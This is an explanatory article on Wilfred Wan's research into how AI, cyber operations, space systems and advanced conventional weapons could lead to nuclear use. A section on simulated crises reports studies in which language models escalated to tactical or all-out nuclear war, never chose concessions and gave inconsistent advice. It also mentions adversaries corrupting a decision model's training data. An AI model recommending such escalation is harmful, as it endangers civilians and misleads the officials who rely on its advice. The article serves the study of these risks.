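# Wilfred Wan on how AI and emerging technologies raise nuclear escalation risk

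## Wan's work and his account of how nuclear weapons could come to be used

Wilfred Wan is a political scientist who studies how a nuclear war might start and how states could make one less likely. He directs the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict, armaments and arms control. His recent work covers artificial intelligence (AI), cyber operations, space systems and advanced conventional weapons. Wan argues that these technologies create new ways for nuclear weapons to come to be used, because they leave leaders less time to decide, make an adversary's intentions harder to read and mix conventional forces with nuclear ones.

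Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not admit to having them. These states say their arsenals are mainly for deterrence, the threat of retaliation so damaging that nobody will dare to attack. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Researchers who study nuclear risk examine how deterrence could still fail, or how a weapon could go off without any government wanting it.

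Wan earned his doctorate at the University of California, Irvine, and later worked at Harvard's Belfer Center, Hitotsubashi University and the United Nations University in Tokyo. He developed most of the ideas discussed here in his next post, at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous UN body in Geneva, where by 2021 he was lead researcher on weapons of mass destruction. He moved to his present job in 2022, according to SIPRI's *Dr Wilfred Wan* page.

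### Escalation and stability

In *Nuclear Escalation Strategies and Perceptions*, Wan (2021) uses a definition of escalation from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. A conflict escalates when it grows in intensity or scope and crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. A state can therefore escalate a war unknowingly, by crossing a threshold that only its opponent considers significant.

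In deliberate escalation, a state widens or intensifies a conflict on purpose. American officials have accused Russia of planning to use or threaten a limited nuclear strike to force an end to a conventional war. Russian officials deny having such a strategy. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts deliberately but does not expect or intend its act to escalate the conflict. For example, an air force might bomb a radar to protect its planes. If the radar also watches for incoming nuclear missiles, the other side may mistake its loss for the start of a nuclear attack.

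In *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Wan (2026) uses a narrow definition of strategic stability from the nuclear policy scholar James Acton, under which states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up their nuclear forces (arms race stability). Crisis stability depends largely on second-strike forces, meaning nuclear weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate. If both sides have such forces and trust in them, neither gains by firing first. A state that fears for its second-strike force has an incentive to fire before losing it, which strategists call "use it or lose it."

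One answer to that fear is launch on warning, a posture that allows a state to retaliate after it detects an attack but before the warheads land. Russia's 2020 principles on nuclear deterrence appear to allow this. They list reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the grounds for considering nuclear use and, as Wan points out, do not say that the missiles must carry nuclear warheads. Launch on warning relies heavily on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack, support decisions and carry nuclear orders. Even missiles that survive an attack cannot be used to retaliate unless the order to fire reaches them.

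### Four pathways to nuclear use

Wan's framework grew out of a disagreement about how to reduce nuclear risk. In the short paper *Nuclear Risk Reduction: The State of Ideas* (2019), Wan collected existing proposals for making nuclear use less likely and found no agreement on which would work. His second study that year, *Nuclear Risk Reduction: A Framework for Analysis*, gives the example of taking weapons off high alert. Supporters expect this to reduce mistaken launches, especially in a crisis, while opponents expect it to weaken deterrence and make an adversary more tempted to strike first.

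To get around the impasse, Wan first asks how nuclear use could begin, then what conditions would lead to it, and only then which measures would remove those conditions. Earlier writers usually divided nuclear use into intentional and inadvertent. Wan finds this too coarse, since a leader who retaliates against an attack that never happened is acting both deliberately and by mistake. He proposes four pathways instead.

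Doctrinal use is nuclear use that follows a state's declared policy, including whatever the policy leaves vague. The risk grows when a state wants its nuclear weapons to deter many kinds of attack and describes those attacks loosely, because individual leaders must then judge whether the conditions have been met. They may even decide that an attack they only expect is enough. Wan's main example is the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which reserved nuclear use for extreme circumstances but included "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" among them without specifying how severe an attack had to be. Elsewhere, it listed chemical, biological, cyber and large-scale conventional aggression as non-nuclear strategic threats. Wan recommends strengthening the stigma against nuclear use, and narrowing and clarifying the circumstances in which states would consider it. He acknowledges that many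 military planners want the vagueness because they think an adversary who doesn't know exactly what would trigger nuclear use will avoid coming close to it. He replies that this depends on restraint by both sides, which is harder to count on when more states have nuclear weapons and they understand deterrence differently.

Escalatory use is the use of nuclear weapons in a conflict or crisis that is already under way. Wan lists conditions for it that include an imbalance of conventional strength, weapons that blur the line between conventional and nuclear, and attacks that weaken a state's ability to retaliate. His historical example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the US Navy dropped depth charges and hand grenades to signal Soviet submarines to surface. Soviet crews did not always understand the signal and at times took it for an attack. One captain told an officer to ready the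 submarine's nuclear torpedo, which the Americans did not know was on board. By some accounts he could not reach the General Staff in Moscow, and he decided against firing only after consulting his officers. To reduce the risk of escalatory use, Wan recommends making states' behavior more predictable, keeping nuclear forces apart from conventional ones, opening hotlines and, above all, preventing crises.

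Unauthorized use is use without the state's approval, whether by its own personnel or by an armed group that has stolen or built a weapon. Political collapse, unreliable staff, launch authority delegated in advance and poorly guarded material make it more likely. Wan's example is the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991. Eight members of the government seized power for about 72 hours and cut President Mikhail Gorbachev's communications, including his link to the officers responsible for his nuclear briefcase, the portable device for authorizing a launch. The defense minister and the chief of the General Staff held two more briefcases, which reportedly stopped working once Gorbachev's lost its connection to the system. The remedy is to deny access through better physical and digital security and more independent oversight. Such oversight is difficult to arrange because governments keep most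 of what they know about the safety of their weapons secret, often from other parts of the same government.

Accidental use results from technical failure or human error. Wan draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are close to inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend tightly on one another, because a small fault can spread before anyone understands it. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported with "high reliability" that an American intercontinental missile was on its way, and then reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had no time to check the system, so he relied on instinct and correctly told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered a satellite's sensors. Wan's remedies include coded locks on weapons, a rule that two people must be present for critical operations,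 confirmation of any warning by two different types of sensor, and shared data on accidents. He adds that each technical safeguard also makes the system more complex and can contain hidden faults.

Wan says that the four categories overlap. Historians dispute whether the submarine captain needed an order from Moscow to fire. If he did, the torpedo would have been an unauthorized use as well as an escalatory one. If Petrov had reported the warning as genuine, a technical fault could have led to retaliation under Soviet doctrine. A crisis makes every pathway more dangerous at once by shortening the time for decisions, raising alert levels and changing who may give orders. The framework therefore cannot be used to divide the total risk into four shares. It is more useful for diagnosing which problem a safeguard addresses, since a coded lock does not fix a vague doctrine and a clearer doctrine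 does not prevent theft.

### From general risk to particular technologies

New technology was part of Wan's account from the start but was not yet central to it. The 2019 framework mentioned anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic missiles, cyberattacks and automation as factors that could worsen the risk on particular pathways. Wan then edited *Closing Pathways to Use* (UNIDIR, 2020), in which six other specialists applied the framework to great-power competition, technology and four regions. John Borrie wrote the chapter on technology. In the opening chapter, Wan expected AI to take on a larger role in early warning and command, and he warned that newer systems in general would be more complex and leave people less time to decide.

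Wan's 2021 study of escalation strategies compared what the United States, Russia and China say about nuclear use with what their rivals believe, and found a wide gap in each case. For example, China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but the head of US Strategic Command has openly doubted that promise. *The Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* (Wan, Kastelic and Krabill, 2021) examined how cyber operations interact with nuclear systems and how those interactions could contribute to escalation. In a commentary on that study, Wan warned that such interactions could cause an inadvertent nuclear war.

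At SIPRI, he co-wrote an October 2025 report with lead author F. Su and others on governing the use of AI in connection with nuclear weapons. Writing alone in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, Wan (2025) argued that AI and other new capabilities were changing the idea of escalation. In his January 2026 paper, he brings the separate strands together as multidomain operations, which combine or cross land, sea, air, cyber, outer space and information. He sets aside the four-part scheme and writes mostly about deliberate and inadvertent escalation. His emphasis has therefore moved toward the escalatory pathway and, to a slightly lesser extent, doctrine. The paper omits theft and terrorism, which took up several pages in 2019.

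The older scheme still helps show where each technology raises the risk of nuclear use. The table combines the mechanisms Wan describes in the 2019 framework, the 2020 volume, the 2021 study of escalation strategies and the 2026 paper.

| Technology | Pathways | How it could contribute to nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| AI and automation | Accidental, escalatory | Hidden faults in warning or command systems; less time for human judgment; fabricated content that misleads leaders in a crisis |
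| Cyber operations | All four | Corrupted warning data; intrusion by outsiders; attacks on NC3 that look like preparation for a nuclear strike; doctrines that count cyberattacks as strategic threats |
| Space systems and anti-satellite weapons | Escalatory, doctrinal | Loss of satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear missions; extension of nuclear deterrence to attacks in space |
| Hypersonic and other advanced conventional weapons | Escalatory, doctrinal | Doubt about a missile's target or warhead; conventional threats to nuclear forces; doctrines that allow a nuclear reply to conventional attack |

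The connection to doctrine is the least certain. In an overview for the Global Challenges Foundation, which also funded the 2026 paper, Wan writes that some states have widened the scope for nuclear use in their doctrines because of technological and military change. But he gives political motives for the two clearest cases in the 2026 paper. Russia extended its nuclear doctrine in 2024 to cover aggression by a non-nuclear state supported by a nuclear-armed one, which Wan explains as an attempt to deter NATO and the West. North Korea adopted a pre-emptive doctrine in 2022 in response to what it saw as aggression by South Korea and the United States. Technology then adds to the kinds of attack that a broadly worded doctrine might cover.

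### What the account rests on

Wan works mainly from public documents, including nuclear doctrines, defense reviews, speeches and statements to UN bodies. He also uses published histories of past incidents and, in the 2026 paper, press and think-tank reports on recent wars. Much of his other material comes from experts. The contributors to the 2020 volume met several other specialists for a two-day workshop in November 2019, and outside reviewers then commented on the chapters. At SIPRI, Wan and his colleagues have also drawn on dialogues held for their research on multidomain escalation.

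Public documents show what governments are willing to say, which may differ from what they believe. A state that accuses its rival of lowering the nuclear threshold may be afraid, or it may want to justify a weapon of its own. Wan allows for this in the 2021 study, noting that states deliberately send signals and that Washington's claim about Russian strategy helped it argue for more flexible nuclear forces.

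Wan also puts no number on the chance of nuclear use in the 2019 framework or the 2026 paper. He treats risk as a function of probability and consequence, but in the closing chapter of the 2020 volume he concedes that the probability is hard to establish in any precise or meaningful way. In 2026 he writes that the pathways to nuclear use are becoming more numerous, but new pathways raise the overall chance only if the old ones have not become safer, and some may have. Wan accepts that modernization can make weapons less prone to accident, though he thinks it may also make them more tempting to use.

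The French strategist Bruno Tertrais goes further and calls the idea of a permanently high nuclear risk a myth, given that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Wan grants that responsible management, rather than luck, may explain this record, but he argues that the management will have to change as the technology in and around nuclear weapons changes. If he is right, decades without nuclear use are weaker evidence about the future than Tertrais supposes, and the risk depends in large part on how the new technologies affect warning, judgment and command.

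## How AI could shorten and distort nuclear decisions

Leaders deciding whether to retaliate against a nuclear attack rely on sensors, computers and officers to detect the attack, interpret it and present the options. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), which Wan wrote with Fei Su, Lora Saalman and Vladislav Chernavskikh, examines how AI could change this process. It covers three parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) where states use AI or might come to use it: strategic warning, targeting and decision support. Outsiders cannot say how much states already use AI in these areas, because governments disclose little about NC3 and each country organizes it differently.

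### Strategic warning

Warning starts with satellites and radars that look for missile launches. American systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track missiles, as Agahi notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). AI could search large volumes of live data faster than human analysts can and flag unusual activity. It could also report an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). Reducing one kind of error often increases the other, because a system that responds to fainter signals also responds to more harmless ones. Su and colleagues think the fear of false negatives, especially of missing a fast or stealthy missile, could push states to add AI and automation more quickly.

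Attacks are so rare that even an accurate system would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, as an illustration, that 1 in 10,000 warning periods contains a real attack, that the system detects 99% of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the periods without one. Over a million periods, the system would detect 99 of the 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of its roughly 1,099 alarms, or 9%, would be real. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

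| Illustrative assumptions | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 9% |
| Detection rises from 99% to 100% | 9% |
| False-alarm rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01% | 50% |
| Two sensors with independent errors must both raise the alarm | 99% |
| 1 in 100 periods contains a real attack, as might happen in a severe crisis | 91% |

Better detection makes little difference here. Reducing false alarms helps considerably, and adding a second sensor helps most, if it does not make the same mistakes as the first. AI could weaken that protection if a single model interpreted the data from both sensors. The last row shows why false alarms are most dangerous during a crisis, when leaders already have reason to expect an attack and are more likely to believe the alarm. These rates are invented, but every real alarm of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false.

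The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983 came from a partly automated Soviet system called Oko. Su and colleagues use the incident to illustrate the danger of relying on immature or poorly tested technology. Petrov could dismiss the warning because Oko reported to a person and could not act on its own. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* points out that nobody can say whether an AI system in his place would have reached the same conclusion. A modern system might have recognized the signal as sunlight reflecting off clouds and raised no alarm, but only if its designers had thought to give it examples.

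Machine-learning systems find patterns in past data, so any system used in nuclear decisions is limited by how few nuclear crises there have been. Militaries can record years of routine flights, exercises and missile tests, but in a crisis forces disperse and behave in ways those records do not show. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) treats this difference between peacetime and crisis behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. Simulated crises can provide more examples, but their value depends on how well their designers can guess what a real crisis would look like.

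### Targeting and decision support

AI can help find and select targets, guide missiles and plan how to get past missile defenses. It may also misidentify targets. In a paper for SIPRI, Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer (2025) list brittleness among the main weaknesses of military AI, meaning that a system that performs well in familiar conditions can fail badly in new ones. A targeting error could send a weapon to the wrong place. Successful targeting is also dangerous because it gives an adversary reason to fear for its own nuclear forces.

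Decision-support systems combine and analyze reports from many sources and may recommend actions. Su and colleagues worry about opacity, the difficulty of working out how a model reached its conclusion from its data. They cite the Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying, who warns that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would complicate decisions and leave people doubting the system's output in an emergency. Opacity also makes corrupted data harder to notice. An adversary could alter a model's training data through a cyber operation, and the officers reading the model's assessments might not notice.

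Over time, operators may also come to trust the system too much, accepting its suggestions without enough scrutiny and even mistaking them for their own judgment. This is called automation bias. Nuclear-armed states that promise to keep people in control of nuclear use therefore address only part of the problem. A president with sole authority to launch could still be choosing from a list of options that software drew up from an assessment nobody had time to check.

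Some of this pressure could come from AI outside NC3. Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that conventional decision-support tools can speed up a whole crisis, including the part that leads to nuclear decisions, and that an opaque recommendation can bias a commander toward acting. Their argument covers many more systems than those involved in the launch decision, and militaries are adopting these conventional tools faster than nuclear ones.

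### Second-strike forces and launch on warning

AI in one country's forces could also leave another country's leaders with less time. Mobile launchers survive by moving and submarines by hiding, so both become vulnerable if an adversary can track them. Su and colleagues find this worry in several countries. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warned that advances in submarine hunting, helped by AI and better sensors, threatened US missile submarines. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in 2018 that China and Russia were increasingly worried about their mobile launchers.

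Neither document shows that such tracking works yet. The Tsinghua researchers described a technology that had not yet matured, and the Livermore report argued for a new mobile missile. But a state may respond to the fear of being tracked before the capability exists. If it doubts that enough of its weapons would survive an attack, it can adopt launch on warning. Its leaders then have to decide while the missiles are in flight, instead of waiting to see what lands. To recover some of the lost minutes, the state may automate more of its warning system. An adversary that sees it preparing to fire sooner has reason to speed up too, and a false alarm on either side becomes more dangerous.

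Officials and scholars often confuse launch on warning with launch under attack. The US Departments of Defense and State use "launch under attack" to mean firing after several independent sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead explodes. Su and colleagues call the American term misleading because it sounds like waiting for the first explosions. In US usage, the two terms differ in how much confirmation leaders require before they fire.

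The authors see signs that nuclear-armed states are keeping these postures or moving toward them. The US government has pointed to China's new missile silos as evidence that China may be adopting launch on warning. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's rocket force, said in 2020 that China could react within minutes and retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. Some analysts think India is building a similar capability, partly because it now stores some Agni missiles in sealed canisters that let crews attach the warheads in advance.

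However, Su and colleagues state that nobody has yet directly linked AI to these efforts. There is evidence for two steps of the cycle, the fear of tracking and the interest in firing early, but not that one caused the other. A frightened state could instead build more silos or make more of its missiles mobile, which may feed an arms race but does not require its leaders to decide faster.

### The BrahMos strike near Rawalpindi

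Su and colleagues' most concrete example of short decision time comes from the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles, reportedly with AI-based guidance and target recognition. One strike targeted Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centers. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30–45 seconds to assess whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

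BrahMos flies at almost three times the speed of sound, or a little under a kilometer per second, while hypersonic weapons fly at five times the speed of sound or more. BrahMos would take five to six minutes to fly 300 kilometers, about ten times the reported 30–45 seconds. If the adviser's figure is right, the missile was within about 40 kilometers of its target when the assessment began. Late detection would explain this, since a cruise missile can fly low enough to stay below a radar's horizon for most of its journey. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, 40 to 60 times as long as Pakistan reportedly had.

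Speed, distance and late detection are enough to explain the 30–45 seconds. AI may have helped the missile find its target, but there is no sign that it shortened the warning. Su and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the experience gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster. The figure also comes from a single politician's account in the press, and that politician's government has an interest in presenting India's strike as reckless.

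Pakistan did not have to choose a response within 45 seconds either. One missile could not have destroyed its whole arsenal, so its leaders could wait until it landed and learn that the warhead was conventional. A larger salvo aimed at the command centers would have been harder to wait out, because leaders might have feared losing the ability to give orders. Faster analysis could help them distinguish a single missile from a salvo, but it could not make waiting safe if they believed their command system would not survive.

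### Language models in simulated crises

Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, can recommend actions as well as sort data. Su and colleagues warn that LLMs could speed up decisions and contribute directly to escalation or nuclear use. They cite *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models play invented nations in wargames. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models tested are now several generations old.

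Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

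Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited military use, appeared in 95% of the games. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be a threat, an alert or a strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. This result has limited relevance to shortened warning because the deadline restricted how many turns the model had left before it lost, not how long it had to think. Payne also acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of the scenario may have contributed to the difference.

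The rules favored escalation too. The side that escalated further gained territory, and each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of being accidentally replaced by a more extreme one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents could only make matters worse and that they caused two of the three all-out wars. Payne reports the same two cases. According to the critique, even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear strikes or worse in at most 11% of its actions, which gives a different impression from the figure of 95% of games.

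Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used single questions instead of a continuing game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the wording and the country that the model was advising. Eight models answered every version five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force in under 2% of its answers but threatened to use it in 8% to 22%.

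Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how they count nuclear use. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. That is still well below 95%, so the game's rules and the interaction between the players probably account for much of the rest. A small tendency toward nuclear use could matter in a long crisis, but neither study measures how often an AI adviser would push a real government toward nuclear war.

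The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found may be the more useful result for decision support. All five runs of the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would see a single confident recommendation and could not tell that asking again might produce a different one. Consistency alone would not make the advice safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

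Simulations like these can show a model's tendencies and how the framing of a question changes its answers, but they cannot reproduce a command system in which officers question reports, consult allies and ask for more information. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and they warn that a model given its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the versions they tested. Neither study examined what people do with a model's advice, which is where automation bias would appear.

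### Whether AI could give leaders more time

Su and colleagues accept that faster processing might give decision makers more time to respond. If software took one minute to confirm what takes analysts five, a leader would have four more minutes to question the warning or call the other side. Better warning could also calm a crisis by showing that an adversary's forces are not preparing to attack. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire argues that AI would greatly improve early warning and detection, and that it should be used throughout NC3 as long as the president still decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

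So far there is little evidence from practice on either side. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear applications are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though some work continues, such as on the cybersecurity of NC3. The department is focusing its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and has used AI to support planning and intelligence analysis for operations in Iran. For the United States, then, AI may most immediately affect nuclear decisions through the intelligence that leaders read before any missile warning arrives.

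More time and better information would not guarantee a better decision. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that warnings, images and reports, accurate or not, can now arrive faster than people can absorb them. They imagine an AI system that correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and an uncertain, worried official who interprets the movement as possible preparation. A more accurate sensor would not prevent this error, because the mistake is in the interpretation.

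Slovic and Lin support their argument with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants considered a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win, but could end sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. Support was 31.6% when the strike would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% when it would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both strikes together, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, but support for using either one rose to 40%. The set of options changed what people chose even though the casualty figures were always explicit. The experiment tested neither AI nor national leaders, but it gives reason to examine how a decision-support system would select and arrange options.

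How much time AI could save also depends on geography and on the state of a country's forces. Between Russia and the United States, faster analysis might save several minutes of a missile's half-hour flight. In a case like Rawalpindi, it could save only part of the 30–45 seconds unless better sensors also detected the missile earlier. In both regions, a government that trusts its second-strike force can wait for an attack to land before responding, which gives it far more time than faster computing could. If AI-aided tracking destroys that trust, faster processing is unlikely to make up for the loss.

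## How cyber, space and conventional operations could cross into nuclear conflict

An attack with drones, malware or conventional missiles can also make a state fear for its nuclear forces, even if the attacker had no interest in them. In his January 2026 paper, Wan explains how such an attack could lead to nuclear use. One state's operation affects a system with a nuclear role, such as a bomber or a communications satellite, and the system's owner has to guess whether the attacker meant to weaken its nuclear forces. The two sides have little shared experience in cyberspace and outer space to guide that guess, so the target may take the operation far more seriously than the attacker expected. If it responds on that basis, the attacker sees the response as an unprovoked escalation and may escalate in turn.

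The danger comes from entanglement, the mixing of conventional and nuclear forces, sensors or networks. An attack on one can affect the other or seem aimed at it. Cold War strategists feared that conventional operations could convince a government that a nuclear strike on its leadership was coming. Wan thinks the problem has grown because more states, including some without nuclear weapons, can now reach nuclear systems with drones, cyber tools and precise missiles. In *Multi-domain escalation risk*, his essay for the Global Challenges Foundation, he calls entanglement "arguably more concerning" than AI in nuclear command systems, which governments have given more attention.

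Recent events partly support Wan's view. Conventional attacks have destroyed nuclear-capable aircraft, while no publicly known crisis has started with AI in a nuclear command system. But a fault in a command system would be much closer to a launch decision, so it could be more dangerous even if it happened less often.

### Operation Spider Web

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones at airfields deep inside Russia. Wan reports that the drones cost at most a few thousand dollars each, that Ukraine had used AI to train them, and that they caused an estimated $7 billion of damage. Ukraine seems to have been targeting the long-range aircraft that fire conventional cruise missiles at its cities. Many of these aircraft are dual-capable, meaning they can deliver conventional or nuclear weapons, so the strike weakened both Russia's conventional and nuclear forces.

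Wan's two texts give very different figures for the bombers lost in Ukraine's attack. The January paper says that 10–13 of the disabled strategic bombers could carry nuclear weapons, a figure from the Russian news site Pravda.ru. The essay, citing a Chatham House commentary, says the attack damaged more than 40 strategic bombers. The larger number matches Ukraine's claim about how many aircraft it hit, and the smaller one matches estimates of how many it destroyed, so the figures don't show that only a quarter to a third of the damaged bombers were nuclear-capable.

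CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers* gives the Ukrainian government's figures, and bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025) gives figures from two US officials. UNITED24 Media's *Satellite Images Confirm 13 Russian Strategic Bombers Destroyed* relies on a Ukrainian group that analyzes public imagery. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives a minimum number of Tu-95MS heavy bombers lost and mentions other types separately.

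| Estimate | Aircraft | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian government (CSIS) | 41 | Hit |
| Ukrainian government (CSIS) | At least 13 | Destroyed |
| US officials (bne IntelliNews) | About 20 | Hit |
| US officials (bne IntelliNews) | 10–11 | Destroyed |
| Imagery analysts (UNITED24 Media) | 13 | Damaged or destroyed: eight Tu-95s, four Tu-22M3s and one An-12 transport plane |
| Carnegie Endowment | At least 7 | Tu-95MS bombers lost |

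The imagery therefore supports a figure of about 12 bombers, all of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Whether all 12 were "strategic" depends on the definition, since US–Russian arms control treaties count the Tu-95MS and the Tu-160 but not the shorter-range Tu-22M3. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* found no evidence that the drones destroyed any Tu-160s. It cites an estimate that Russia had 52 Tu-95MS bombers before the attack, but notes "significant uncertainty." Losing seven or eight would reduce that fleet by 13–15%, well below the 34% of cruise-missile carriers that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said the operation had damaged or destroyed.

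Wan overstates the effect of the Spider Web attack when he writes that it effectively undermined Russia's nuclear forces. Russia cannot replace the Tu-95 bombers it lost because it no longer builds them, but most of its strategic warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines, which the drones did not hit. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* that Russia has nearly finished replacing most of its nuclear-capable systems with newer ones. Russia could still retaliate after the attack, so it had little reason to use its nuclear forces before losing more of them.

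The attack forced Russian leaders to make the kind of guess Wan describes, about whether Western governments had helped and whether Ukraine had meant to damage the nuclear force. Ukraine reportedly told no one beforehand, including the United States, so a state without nuclear weapons put relations between nuclear powers at risk on its own initiative. Some Russian experts suggested a nuclear response and some military bloggers demanded one, but Wan found no similar calls from officials. He argues in his essay that the attack could have been catastrophic if Russia had seen it as a Western attempt to inflict "strategic defeat" by weakening its nuclear forces. Nobody can test that claim directly, but it implies that Russia's view of who was responsible could have mattered more than the number of bombers it lost.

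### Satellites that serve two purposes

On February 24, 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a cyberattack hit the American company Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network and cut internet access across Ukraine. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States attributed the attack to Moscow, and Wan thinks the target was probably the Ukrainian military's communications.

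KA-SAT had no known nuclear role and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so this attack could not have started a nuclear crisis in the way Wan describes. But it shows that an army may attack satellite communications at the start of a war. Nuclear forces use satellites to detect launches, watch an adversary and pass on orders, and some of those satellites also serve conventional forces. An attacker might disable one to hamper troops on the ground, but its owner might think the attacker was trying to stop its nuclear forces from detecting threats or communicating. In his 2019 framework, Wan added that space debris could put such satellites at risk.

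The loss of an early-warning satellite would be especially hard to interpret. Its owner might not know whether a fault or an enemy had caused the loss, and would have one fewer sensor that could show whether missiles were on the way. Project Ploughshares' *From Stockholm to Islamabad*, a participant's account of a SIPRI workshop on space and nuclear risk, warns that the time to interpret such an event is short and shrinking. Ground-based radars would also detect missiles, but only later in their flight.

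Approaching a satellite can cause alarm even if the satellite isn't damaged. In Wan's hypothetical case, a state maneuvers a spacecraft toward another country's dual-use satellite without giving notice. The state may regard this as an inspection or a mild signal, while the other country prepares for an attack. Governments have not agreed on how close is too close. Ministries within one government may also disagree, because military, commercial and political interests overlap in space, and a confused response makes the next move harder to predict. Wan gives no real example of a maneuver that brought two nuclear powers close to war.

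### Direct and indirect cyber risks

In a 2021 study, Wan and colleagues distinguish cyber operations that reach nuclear forces or their support systems from those that affect nuclear decisions without reaching either.

Missile submarines are the clearest example of direct risk, because many nuclear-armed states count on them to survive a first strike. Even a submarine disconnected from the internet can be compromised through a supplier, or during construction or maintenance. In the 1990s, American testers found back-door access to the system that broadcasts launch orders to Trident submarines. In 2021, malware targeted a Russian contractor involved in developing submarines, apparently without success. Discovering such an intrusion during a crisis could make a government doubt that it could retaliate. It might not be able to tell whether the intruder meant to spy or to disable the system,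 because both require access. The danger is greater for states with small or less varied arsenals, since one compromised system may account for much of their deterrent.

A cyber operation can raise nuclear risk indirectly by helping a conventional attack. In 2007 Israel allegedly used one to blind Syrian air defenses, which let aircraft without stealth technology bomb a suspected nuclear reactor. Against a nuclear-armed state, the same technique could expose missile bases to bombing even if the hackers never entered a nuclear computer. Cyber operations can also disrupt communications, spread false information or push leaders into acting quickly. A promise not to interfere with nuclear command systems would therefore remove only part of the danger.

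Some researchers expect cyber operations to be less likely to cause escalation, because a state that cannot identify its attacker may hesitate to retaliate. Wan and colleagues accept that this could happen, but reply that large operations leave more traces than ordinary cybercrime, and that a government might act on circumstantial evidence if the target were sensitive enough. A government seems most likely to do this in a crisis, when it already has a suspect.

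Wan's 2026 paper argues that a state may tolerate minor intrusions individually but later decide that together they amount to a use of force, especially if they damage equipment or essential services. NATO members similarly declared in 2021 that the cumulative effect of significant malicious cyber activities might, in some circumstances, amount to an armed attack, which could trigger the alliance's collective defense commitment. The attacker may judge each operation separately while the target considers their combined effect, so neither knows which operation will cross the threshold.

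Wan points to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and to repeated disruption of Ukraine's power supply. These cases show that cyber operations can do physical damage, but they are weaker evidence of how a nuclear-armed target would react, because neither Iran nor Ukraine had nuclear weapons.

### False reports in the India–Pakistan conflict

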